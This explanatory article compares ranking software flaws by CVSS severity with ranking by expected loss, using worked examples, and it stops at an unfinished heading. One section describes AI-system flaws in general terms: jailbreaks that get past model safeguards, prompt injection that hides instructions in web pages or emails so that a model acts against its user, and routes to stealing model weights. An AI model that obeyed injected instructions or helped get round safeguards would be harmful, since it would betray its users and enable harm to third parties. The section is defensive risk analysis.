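# Ranking security flaws by expected loss or by severity, and which works for AI systems

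## Why flaws must be ranked, and which flaws an AI system has

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to do something the system's owner does not allow. People who run or maintain software learn of far more flaws than they have time to repair, so they have to rank them. Many rank by severity, which is how bad a flaw is technically, whether or not anyone will ever use it. The main alternative is expected loss, which also takes account of how likely an attack is, whether the attacker can reach the flawed component, and how much loss the attack would cause. Researchers can check both methods against records of real attacks on ordinary software, but such records barely exist for some flaws peculiar to AI systems.

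### More flaws than fixes

Most publicly known software flaws carry a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-5194, and the yearly number of new CVEs more than doubled in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes the increase to AI, which it says helped researchers find most of the new flaws (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Google's threat analysts saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

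Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, which lists 1,363 of them in its own catalogue of exploited flaws. The percentage has held steady while the total grew. If that figure is right, a team repairing flaws in random order would make about seventy repairs for every one that fixed a flaw with known attacks.

The 1.4% is a rough figure that depends heavily on who is counting. For the first eight months of 2026, Google counted 141 exploited flaws, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogues, counted 674. The counts differ partly because Google included only flaws that were both new and exploited in those months, whereas a catalogue can add an old flaw whenever evidence of an attack turns up. Zero Day Clock's makers decline to divide exploited flaws by CVEs. More organisations may now issue CVEs, so the total grows partly for reasons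 unrelated to attackers. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so many of this autumn's flaws have not yet had time to join the list. Catalogues also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

Repairs have not kept up. The best public record of the backlog is a ledger kept by Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. This work is part of Project Glasswing, which also gives outside organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model for the same purpose. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who found 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project.

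The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) identifies the 217 as the part of those 629 whose ledger status is "fixed". Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them by 2 November. They have had little time to patch some of the rest, since more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after early September.

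A longer queue forms before flaws reach the maintainers. Claude had found 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says this human review is the rate-limiting step. So people have to decide which candidates to check first, which confirmed flaws to report first and which reported flaws to repair first.

AI may eventually shorten the repair queue as well as lengthen it, but the early evidence is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaves, and both models had a low success rate. Patches often covered only some of the vulnerable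 code, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. Results on six hard flaws are little evidence about easier ones, and the models date from mid-2026, but for now a skilled person still has to check the fix.

Meanwhile, leaving a flaw unfixed is becoming more dangerous, because a flaw that one model can find can increasingly be found by another. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for shortening the time between a private report and public disclosure. From January 2027, maintainers will get 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for both.

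### The terms, in one example

Suppose a dental practice runs its own website for booking appointments, and the booking software has a flaw that lets a visitor read other patients' records. Once someone reports it, the flaw gets a CVE. An exploit is the code or method that puts the flaw to use. The flaw counts as exploited once attackers have used it against a real target, not when a researcher has only shown on a test machine that it would work. The practice's label printer software also has a flaw, which would give an attacker full control of the attached computer, but only from inside the office network.

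Severity belongs to the flaw itself and is the same wherever the software runs. An assessor might call the booking flaw high and the printer flaw critical, because full control is worse than reading records. The other terms depend on circumstances:

- **Exploitation probability** is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw within a stated period and population. Say it is 10% for each flaw, over a year, at any one practice where an attacker can reach it.
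- **Exposure** is how far the flawed component is present, reachable and in use. The booking page is open to the whole internet, so its exposure is 1. To reach the printer an attacker must first get into the office network, which might happen to one practice in fifty in a year, so its exposure is 0.02.
- **Impact** is the loss that follows if the attack succeeds, in money or another stated unit. Say $50,000 for the leaked records and $80,000 for the seized computer.

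Expected loss is the product of the three. For the booking flaw it is 0.10 × 1 × $50,000, or $5,000 a year, and for the printer flaw it is 0.10 × 0.02 × $80,000, or $160 a year. People use "risk" for any of these quantities, but in ranking it is best used only for expected loss.

Severity and impact are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to its ledger, defines severity as "the assessor's rating of impact". An assessor who has never seen the dental practice can only rate the impact on a typical system, which may be very different from the practice's own.

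Ranking by severity means repairing the flaw with the highest severity rating first. The usual rating is CVSS, a score from 0 to 10. Ranking by expected loss means first repairing the flaw whose repair removes the most expected loss for the work it takes. If both repairs take the practice's technician a day, the technician would fix the printer first when ranking by severity and the booking page first when ranking by expected loss.

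Most rules used in practice mix severity with expected loss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, sort by severity. Since 26 October they have accepted private reports only for high and critical flaws, and everything below that goes to a public list. Anthropic's disclosure deadlines also depend on severity, but once there is evidence of an attack, the deadline drops to seven days whatever the rating.

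The US cybersecurity agency CISA has moved furthest towards expected loss. Under a directive that CISA (2026) announced in June, federal agencies must prioritise repairs by four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. For the worst combination, Cornelißen notes, the agency must make the repair within three days and check whether an intruder got in first. Lower-risk flaws can wait. The four criteria cover probability, exposure and impact, but as yes-or-no answers and coarse grades rather than dollar amounts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud suppliers to the US government, requires those suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

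Severity ratings bunch at the top, which is one reason to want another way to rank flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic reports the more serious flaws first, which pushes both figures up. Still, a label that covers half the queue or more does little to help a maintainer decide what to fix first. Attackers don't seem to have followed the labels either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for two, compared with the six or so expected at the general rate of 1.4%. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small, many of the flaws are recent, and VulnCheck sells data for ranking flaws.

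### Four kinds of flaw in an AI system

An AI system consists of a model, the software that runs it, the material it reads and the machines that store it. Its flaws fall into four kinds, and "exploited" means something different for each.

**Ordinary bugs in the software around the model.** Web servers, code libraries, chat interfaces and the connectors that let a model use other programs have the same kinds of bugs as any other software. As in the dental practice example, exploitation means that an attacker used the bug against a running system. The loss falls on whoever runs the software and on the people whose data it holds. This is the kind of flaw with a proper public record. Bugs get CVEs, KEV lists many of those that attackers have used, and EPSS, a public forecasting system, estimates each day how likely each CVE is to be exploited. The record is thinner for software that a company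 runs only on its own servers, because the company can fix a bug without telling anyone.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People exploit jailbreaks all the time, if that includes every researcher or curious user who tries one and gets an answer. For ranking, what matters is whether someone used the jailbreak to get real help with a harm that the safeguards were there to prevent. The person who suffers that harm, such as a fraud victim, is often neither the developer nor a customer and has no say in which jailbreak the developer fixes first. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set the impact too low. Jailbreaks rarely get CVEs, and the evidence of their use is mostly in developers' own logs, from which they publish selected cases.

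**Prompt-injection routes.** Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user or operator. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The flaw to be ranked is the route that connects a place where an outsider can put text with an action the model can take. An attacker has exploited the route once hidden instructions have made a system in real use send, reveal, change or delete something against its user's or operator's wishes. The user or the organisation that deployed the model bears the loss, which depends heavily on what they allowed the model to access. The public record is incomplete. Some routes in named products get CVEs, but a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and the victim may never learn the cause.

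**Paths to the weights.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A path to the weights usually combines several weaknesses, such as a stolen password, an account with too much access and an unmonitored storage server, or it may run through an employee. An attacker who exploits such a path gets a copy of the weights. The developer loses the commercial value of keeping them secret, and the public bears any harm the new holders do with the model. Fixing the flaws afterward doesn't get the copy back. Too few cases are known to estimate how often this happens, and a company whose weights were stolen might not notice or might choose not to disclose it.

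There is thus the most evidence about ordinary bugs, where a single incident usually does limited damage, and the least about weight theft, where one incident could do a great deal. This makes ranking by expected loss difficult, because the probability estimate matters most for the flaws with the least evidence behind it. Ranking by severity is no easier, because nearly every path to the weights would get the top grade and the defender would need another way to choose among them.

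### What it means for one ranking to beat the other

One ranking is better than another if following it prevents more loss for the same work. To test this, two teams could take the same list of flaws and the same number of working hours, each fix flaws in the order of its own ranking until the hours run out, and then compare the losses their repairs averted.

A fair comparison of the two rankings needs outcomes that neither team knew beforehand. If the judge scores repairs with the same probabilities and dollar figures that produced the expected-loss ranking, that ranking is certain to win, as it did at the dental practice. Real losses would be ideal, but victims seldom publish them, so researchers generally count how many of the flaws that attackers later exploited each ranking had put near the top. This count treats a trivial attack and a ruinous one alike. The comparison should also include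 the time spent estimating, which a team could have spent on repairs.

Estimates of expected loss can be inaccurate and still be useful, as long as they put the flaws in a better order than severity would. In the dental example, the booking flaw stays ahead until the estimates are wrong, relative to each other, by a factor of about thirty. An error that large would be surprising for a well-documented software bug, but not for a jailbreak or a path to the model's weights. It is an open question whether ranking by such rough estimates would still prevent more loss than ranking by severity.

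## How CVSS turns a flaw into a severity score

A severity score requires much less information than an estimate of expected loss. Under CVSS, an assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a published method turns the answers into a score. The system belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3.1 is the better place to start because its formula is short enough to work out on a calculator.

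### The v3.1 formula

Version 3.1 has eight questions, which FIRST calls base metrics. Four concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, and three concern what the attacker gains. The eighth, scope, is whether the damage crosses into something that a different security authority controls, such as from an application into the operating system beneath it. Every answer except the one for scope has a fixed weight.

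| Metric | What the assessor decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
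| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the version of the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the component down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

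The assessor writes the answers as a string called a vector, which pairs each metric's abbreviation with the first letter of its answer. A vector that begins AV:N/AC:L, for example, means a network attack of low complexity. Suppose the rest of that vector says that the attacker needs no privileges and no user interaction, that the scope is unchanged and that all three impacts are high. The whole vector then describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit reliably over a network, without an account or anyone's help, and that gives complete control of the affected component. The score takes four steps:

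1. Combine the three impact weights: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148. Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact sub-score, 5.873.
2. Multiply the four exploitability weights together and then by 8.22: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. This is the exploitability sub-score.
3. Add the two sub-scores: 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760.
4. Round up to one decimal place: 9.8.

CVSS rounds scores up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1, while 4.00 stays at 4.0. A flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit, and no score can exceed 10. If the scope changes, the impact formula changes slightly, the lower two privilege weights rise to 0.68 and 0.50, and the sum increases by a further 8%. The flaw above would score 10.0 if only its scope answer were different. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

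The label printer flaw at the dental practice would get the 9.8 vector. Attackers can reach it only from inside the office network, but FIRST's v3.1 guidance is to answer "Network" for such flaws too. The booking flaw lets outsiders read records without altering them or taking the site down, so only confidentiality counts towards its impact sub-score, which is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Its total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. That makes the printer flaw critical and the booking flaw high.

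The formula adds impact to exploitability, whereas expected loss multiplies impact by probability. Adding means that an attack with a serious impact can still get a substantial score when hardly anyone could carry it out. For example, a flaw that gives complete control scores 6.0 even if the attacker needs physical access to the machine, administrator rights, help from a user and conditions beyond their control. That is higher than the 5.3 for a flaw that leaks a little information to anyone on the internet.

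### "Exploitability" means technical ease

In CVSS, exploitability means "the ease and technical means by which the vulnerability can be exploited". The assessor assumes that the attacker has found the flaw and knows the target well. An abandoned hobby program and an email server used by thousands of companies can therefore have the same exploitability score, although attackers are far more likely to target the email server.

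The attack vector metric includes a small element of likelihood. FIRST gives network attacks the highest weight because it assumes more people could attempt them. But the number of people who could attack a flaw is a poor predictor of whether anyone will, since attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws.

Version 3.1 also has optional "temporal" metrics. One of these, exploit code maturity, does concern the likelihood of attack, but it has little effect on the score. Its lowest weight, for a flaw with no known exploit code, is 0.91. This reduces a score of 9.8 to 8.918, which CVSS rounds up to 9.0, still critical.

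FIRST warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". INCIBE-CERT, Spain's national response team, noted in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that version 3.1 came with much the same warning. Many users still leave out the adjustments that FIRST recommends. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Of these, 59% used it to prioritise flaws, but only 55% used any of the optional metrics at work.

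### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 has new questions and a new way of scoring the answers. It replaces the scope metric with separate ratings of confidentiality, integrity and availability for the vulnerable system and for any other systems that the attack damages. Attack complexity now covers only the defences that an attacker must defeat. A new metric, attack requirements, covers obstacles that aren't security measures, such as having to act in the brief moment when two processes overlap. User interaction now has three possible answers, which separate attacks where the victim only opens a web page from those where the victim clicks through a warning.

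FIRST also renamed the temporal metrics "threat metrics" and cut them to one, exploit maturity. An analyst can record that attackers have used the flaw or have tools for doing so, that demonstration code is public, or that neither is known. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the calculation assumes the worst of these if nobody fills in the metric, so threat information can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. FIRST wants people to label their scores because a base score and a fully adjusted one mean different things. CVSS-B is base only, CVSS-BT adds threat, CVSS-BE adds the user's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three.

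A table ranked by experts has replaced the v3.1 formula. The metrics that affect the score allow about 15 million combinations, too many to rank by hand, so FIRST sorted them into groups of roughly equal severity. The groups are defined by three levels for how easily an attacker gets in, two for the obstacles, five for damage to the vulnerable system (allowing for how much its owner depends on it), three for damage elsewhere and three for exploit maturity. That makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 groups.

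Experts then compared pairs of groups and judged which was more severe. FIRST used Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from their game results, to turn these judgments into a single order from least to most severe. Five of the CVSS committee's more than 30 members marked where they thought medium, high and critical should begin. FIRST averaged their opinions and spread the groups in each band across that band's scores.

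To score a flaw, a calculator looks up its group in a table, which lists the score for the most severe combination in that group. The calculator then subtracts a little for each way the flaw is milder, in proportion to the gap between that group's score and the next one down. The v4.0 equivalent of the 9.8 vector, with no damage to other systems, scores 9.3.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

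The oldest complaint about the v3.1 formula is that it does arithmetic on ratings that only indicate order. It assigns 0.56 to "high" confidentiality loss and 0.22 to "low". High loss is worse by definition, but nothing in the definitions makes it about two and a half times as bad. Wunder and colleagues cite a critique by Spring and colleagues, who say the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified".

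The choice of weights affects rankings. For example, two flaws might both be exploitable by anyone over the internet. One leaks everything but does no other damage, and it scores 7.5. The other causes a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it scores 7.3. If the weight for "low" were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would score 7.6 and overtake the first. Somebody has to decide which flaw is worse, because the labels "low" and "high" don't determine that.

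FIRST's committee set the weights by assigning real flaws to severity bands and then working with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores fitted those bands. They accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination that the committee considered high could score 9.3, which is critical. The formula is best understood as a record of expert opinion. Its scores put flaws in an order that the committee broadly endorsed, but the distances between scores mean very little. A 9.8 isn't twice as bad as a 4.9. Averaging the scores of all the flaws on a network, or multiplying a score by a probability, wrongly treats the scores as measured quantities.

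Version 4.0 handles this better because its designers asked experts which of two groups is worse. That question requires only an order, which is all the categories provide. The small deductions within groups still involve some arithmetic on ordered steps. A larger doubt about both versions is whether the experts' sense of severity has much to do with the losses that attacks cause, which no method of combining their opinions can resolve.

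Another complaint is that too many flaws share the top scores. A team with two hundred flaws at 9.8, for example, needs another way to choose among them. The v3.1 base metrics allow 2,592 combinations but at most 101 scores, and especially few of those scores are in the critical band. If the scope is unchanged, a flaw can be critical only with the worst answer to all four exploitability questions, and the only possible critical scores are 9.1, 9.4 and 9.8.

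Flaws tie mostly because CVSS scores are based on a few coarse questions. More decimal places wouldn't separate tied flaws, because the assessor has recorded nothing else that distinguishes them. Version 4.0 has more questions, but its critical band still has only eleven possible scores, from 9.0 to 10.0.

### Disagreement between raters

A score's accuracy also depends on the assessor's answers, and assessors often answer differently. Wunder and colleagues tested this in the winter of 2020–21 with 196 participants who had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years. Each participant used v3.1 to score four of eight flaws. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three metrics that experienced assessors had said caused arguments.

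Participants agreed least about scope. For each of the five flaws on which the study examined it, about 60% answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed", and the agreement coefficient was below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing a coin ten times.

Participants did somewhat better on the other two metrics. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, and 58% of participants thought that exploiting it required user interaction. FIRST says in its examples that it does, because the victim has to open the page.

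People also disagreed with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two new ones, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of participants changed their rating.

Experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how many of the participants' answers matched FIRST's guidance. Consulting the documentation while scoring helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

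These results probably overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose metrics and flaws that they expected to be difficult to score. Two of the four flaws in the follow-up involved a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. Participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But the flaws included the three most common and damaging types on a widely used list, so disagreement isn't limited to unusual flaws. The study also left out disagreements over the impact metrics, which carry the most weight in the formula, because their values depend so heavily on how the software is used.

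How much a disagreement matters depends on the flaw. If a flaw gives an attacker complete control once a user opens a file, an assessor who answers "local" scores it 7.8 and one who answers "network" scores it 8.8, and both scores are rated high. If assessors disagree over whether a network attack that gives complete control needs a user's help, their scores are 8.8 and 9.8, and only the second is rated critical. Version 4.0 drops scope and spells out the user interaction cases, which should remove some of the worst disagreements, though the study can't show whether it has.

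### The case for CVSS

Most of the participants who called CVSS inconsistent also called it useful, with good reason. The base score needs no attack data, so an assessor can produce one from a technical description on the day a flaw becomes public, or before anyone outside the company knows about it, when there is seldom any record of attacks. Participants reported taking a median of five minutes to score a flaw.

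FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it. A reader who disagrees with one of the assessor's answers can therefore change it and recalculate the score, which isn't possible with a vendor's private "critical" label.

Users can also adjust the score to their own circumstances. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, putting a firewall in front of the vulnerable system lowers the flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.7, and adding an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack lowers it to 7.7. The score stays at 7.7 if the vulnerable system also runs only some of the time. The guide estimates that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, so replacing the worst-case default with real threat information should lower the scores of most flaws.

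These adjustments can correct the order at the dental practice. Suppose the technician uses v3.1's environmental metrics to record that the printer software is behind the office firewall and that the confidentiality of the booking records matters a great deal. The printer flaw's score then falls from 9.8 to 8.8, and the booking flaw's rises from 7.5 to 9.3. The technician would now fix the booking page first, as they would if ranking by expected loss.

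The adjusted scores still don't show how much more the booking flaw matters. They are half a point apart, while the expected losses were $5,000 and $160 a year. If the booking repair took ten days and the printer repair took one, the booking repair would still prevent about three times as much expected loss per day of work, but the technician couldn't work that out from the scores. FIRST reasonably describes a fully adjusted score as "much closer" to risk, but it places monetary losses outside the scope of CVSS.

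### Who assigns the scores

For years many defenders got their scores from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's analysts aimed to examine every CVE and add a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April 2026 they stopped trying to cover them all. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The analysts processed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

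NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws: those in CISA's KEV catalogue, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical, such as programs that run with elevated privileges (The Hacker News, 2026). All other flaws, including the backlog from before March 2026, stay in the database without a scheduled analysis, though users can request one for a particular flaw by email.

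NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when a flaw already has one from the organisation that issued the CVE, which is often the software's maker. This is closer to what FIRST intended, since it expects base scores to come from whoever maintains the product and knows it best. But a maker may prefer its products to look safe, and defenders lose a routine second opinion, which could differ greatly from the first. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares its assessments with those of CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. For CVE-2019-9493, one assessor judged that the attack needed a user's help and harmed only integrity, which scores 6.5 under the v3.1 formula. The other judged that it needed no help and caused a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which scores 9.8.

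Other flaws may get no score from anyone. When NIST announced the change, about 10,000 flaws from 2025 still had no CVSS score, according to VulnCheck figures reported by The Hacker News. Defenders who rank by severity have to score such flaws themselves, buy scores from a supplier or leave them unranked. NIST chose which flaws to score first by known exploitation and by where the software runs. It couldn't have used severity, since many of the flaws had no score yet.

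## How expected loss ranks flaws and fixes

To rank flaws by expected loss, a defender has to estimate how often attackers will try to exploit each one, what share of attempts will succeed, and how much each success will cost. These estimates are less certain than a base score, but multiplying them gives an expected loss in money per year, which the defender can compare with the cost of a fix.

### The parts of the formula

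The 10% exploitation probability for the dental practice's booking page combines two quantities: how many times a year attackers try the flaw, and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If they try it twice a year and each attempt has a 5% chance, the calculation becomes:

attempts per year × chance of success × exposure × impact = 2 × 0.05 × 1 × $50,000 = $5,000 a year

Multiplying attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds gives the average number of successful attacks a year, here 0.1. When successful attacks are rare, this average almost equals the probability of at least one. If attempts come independently and at a steady rate, that probability is 9.5% here. With twenty attempts a year, the average would be one success, but the probability of at least one would be 63%. A defender should use the average if every break-in causes a new loss, and the probability if the damage can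 happen only once.

Engineers have used a similar formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, for floods since the nineteenth century. In the flood example from the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the threat is how often the river carries a given volume of water, the vulnerability (here a probability rather than a flaw) is the chance that the levee fails to hold it, and the consequence is the damage to property on the flood plain.

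Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) applies the same idea to information security in more detail. In the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), risk depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency of losses depends on how often attackers act against an asset and how susceptible it is to them. Attackers must come into contact with the asset and then decide to act, and susceptibility depends on their capability compared with the asset's resistance. Losses are either primary, such as the staff time spent restoring a system, or secondary, such as fines and lost customers. The institute used to call susceptibility "vulnerability" but changed the word to reduce confusion, according to its *FAIR Standards Update*.

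| Part of the formula | Booking page | Older formula | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts where attackers can reach the flaw | 2 a year | Threat | Threat event frequency |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | Vulnerability | Susceptibility |
| Exposure | 1 | Part of threat | Part of contact frequency |
| Impact | $50,000 | Consequence | Loss magnitude |

Exposure should enter the calculation only once. If the practice counted attempts on its own website, the count already reflects how easily attackers can reach it. EPSS covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so a defender has to add local exposure separately. EPSS supplies only the threat part of the formula, and FIRST warns in *What is EPSS?* against treating it as a risk score.

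### Ranking repairs by value per hour

Expected loss ranks flaws, but the defender has to choose between fixes. This section measures the value of a fix by the expected loss it removes per hour of work. Suppose a team has 40 hours to work on four reachable flaws, and each fix removes its flaw completely.

| Flaw | CVSS | Yearly probability | Loss if exploited | Expected loss a year | Hours to fix | Loss removed per hour |
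|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 0.2% | $2,000,000 | $4,000 | 40 | $100 |
| B | 7.5 | 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 | 20 | $3,000 |
| C | 9.1 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 100 | $500 |
| D | 6.5 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $5,000 |

If the team ranks the flaws by severity, the order is A, C, B, D, and it would spend all 40 hours on A to remove $4,000 of expected loss. Ranking by value per hour changes the order to D, B, C, A. The team would then fix D and B in 24 hours and remove $80,000 of expected loss, with 16 hours left over.

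Ranking the flaws by expected loss, without repair times, gives the order B, C, D, A. A team that followed this order strictly would fix B, start on C and run out of time with 80 hours of work on C still to do. It would have removed $60,000 of expected loss and would not have started D, which takes four hours to fix.

The order matters even if the team eventually fixes everything. The four repairs together take 164 hours, or about four working weeks, and each flaw remains a risk until its repair is finished. Over that time the team can expect to lose about $9,600 if it works in order of severity and about $4,000 if it works in order of value per hour. For a single team working through a fixed list, no order does better than value per hour, because moving a repair ahead of a neighbour with more value per hour always increases the expected loss.

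Fixes can include controls other than patches. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) distinguishes controls that make losses less frequent from controls that make them smaller, and a defender can value either kind by the expected loss it removes. Suppose a two-hour firewall change would cut the probability for C from 5% to 1%. It would remove $40,000 of expected loss, or $20,000 per hour of work, so it should come first. The full repair of C would then remove only the remaining $10,000, or $100 per hour, which is no better than A.

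### When the simple rule fails

Choosing which repairs to make in a fixed number of hours is a knapsack problem, named after filling a weight-limited bag with the most valuable set of items. Each repair *i* takes *wᵢ* hours and reduces expected loss by *vᵢ*. The defender sets *xᵢ* to 1 for the chosen repairs and 0 for the rest, and maximises Σ *vᵢxᵢ* while keeping Σ *wᵢxᵢ* within the hours available. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) proves that choosing which flaws to fix against several types of attacker is at least as hard as this problem.

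Working down the list by value per hour is a "greedy" rule, because the team always takes the best next item without looking ahead. The rule would give the best possible result if half a repair gave half the benefit, but most repairs give no benefit until they are complete. Suppose a fifth flaw, E, takes 40 hours to fix and the repair removes $100,000 of expected loss. At $2,500 an hour, E ranks after D and B. A team following the rule would fix those two first and have too little time left for E, although fixing E alone would have removed $20,000 more. To avoid this, the team can compare the greedy selection with the single most valuable repair that fits the available time, and do whichever removes more expected loss. This guarantees at least half of the best possible reduction, and the shortfall is usually much smaller when each repair takes only a small part of the available time.

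In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2012) tested ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost on simulated risks. This rule achieved 98% to 100% of the greatest possible reduction, except at the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks. Simpler formulas that leave out cost, such as probability × impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60%. In these simulations, the factors were independent and no repair affected the value of another.

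In practice, repairs often affect each other. One upgrade to a software library may remove a dozen flaws, none of which would justify the work by itself. *KEVGraph* (2026) therefore ranks upgrades instead of flaws. It finds the fewest upgrades that cover every fixable flaw and, among equally short plans, picks the one that fixes the flaws in KEV soonest. This minimises the number of upgrades rather than the expected loss. A team with loss estimates can instead rank upgrades by the total expected loss each would remove per hour of work.

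Flaws also interact when they lie on the same route to a target. If an attacker needs two flaws in succession to reach a database, fixing either one removes the whole loss, so the second repair adds nothing. The method in *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) allows for this by choosing the flaw whose repair most reduces the total risk, recalculating, and repeating until the risk falls below a limit. It can still go wrong if either flaw alone gives access to the database, because neither repair looks worthwhile while the other flaw remains open. The team then has to value the pair as a single repair.

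Severity scores don't show which routes attackers can take through a network. In *VulnGym* (2026), a simulation of skilled attackers moving through a layered network, fixing the flaws with the highest CVSS scores didn't necessarily protect the assets the attackers wanted. Prioritizing the most important assets worked better.

The four-flaw example also assumes that anyone on the team can do any of the work. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) modelled what would happen if teams at five software organisations lent each other up to a quarter of their capacity. The share of critical work they could handle rose by 85 percentage points at one organisation and not at all at another. The gain depended on whether people with the right expertise had time to spare. Where they don't, each team needs its own budget and ranking.

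Ranking flaws cannot clear a backlog when new ones arrive faster than people can fix them. In the Apache and Mozilla issue trackers that Stucke studied, at least 94% of new issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. With the same capacity, handling the most severe issues first would still have cut the wait for critical ones by an estimated 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. The trackers contain bugs of all kinds, so the figures for security flaws could be quite different.

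### When severity gives the same order

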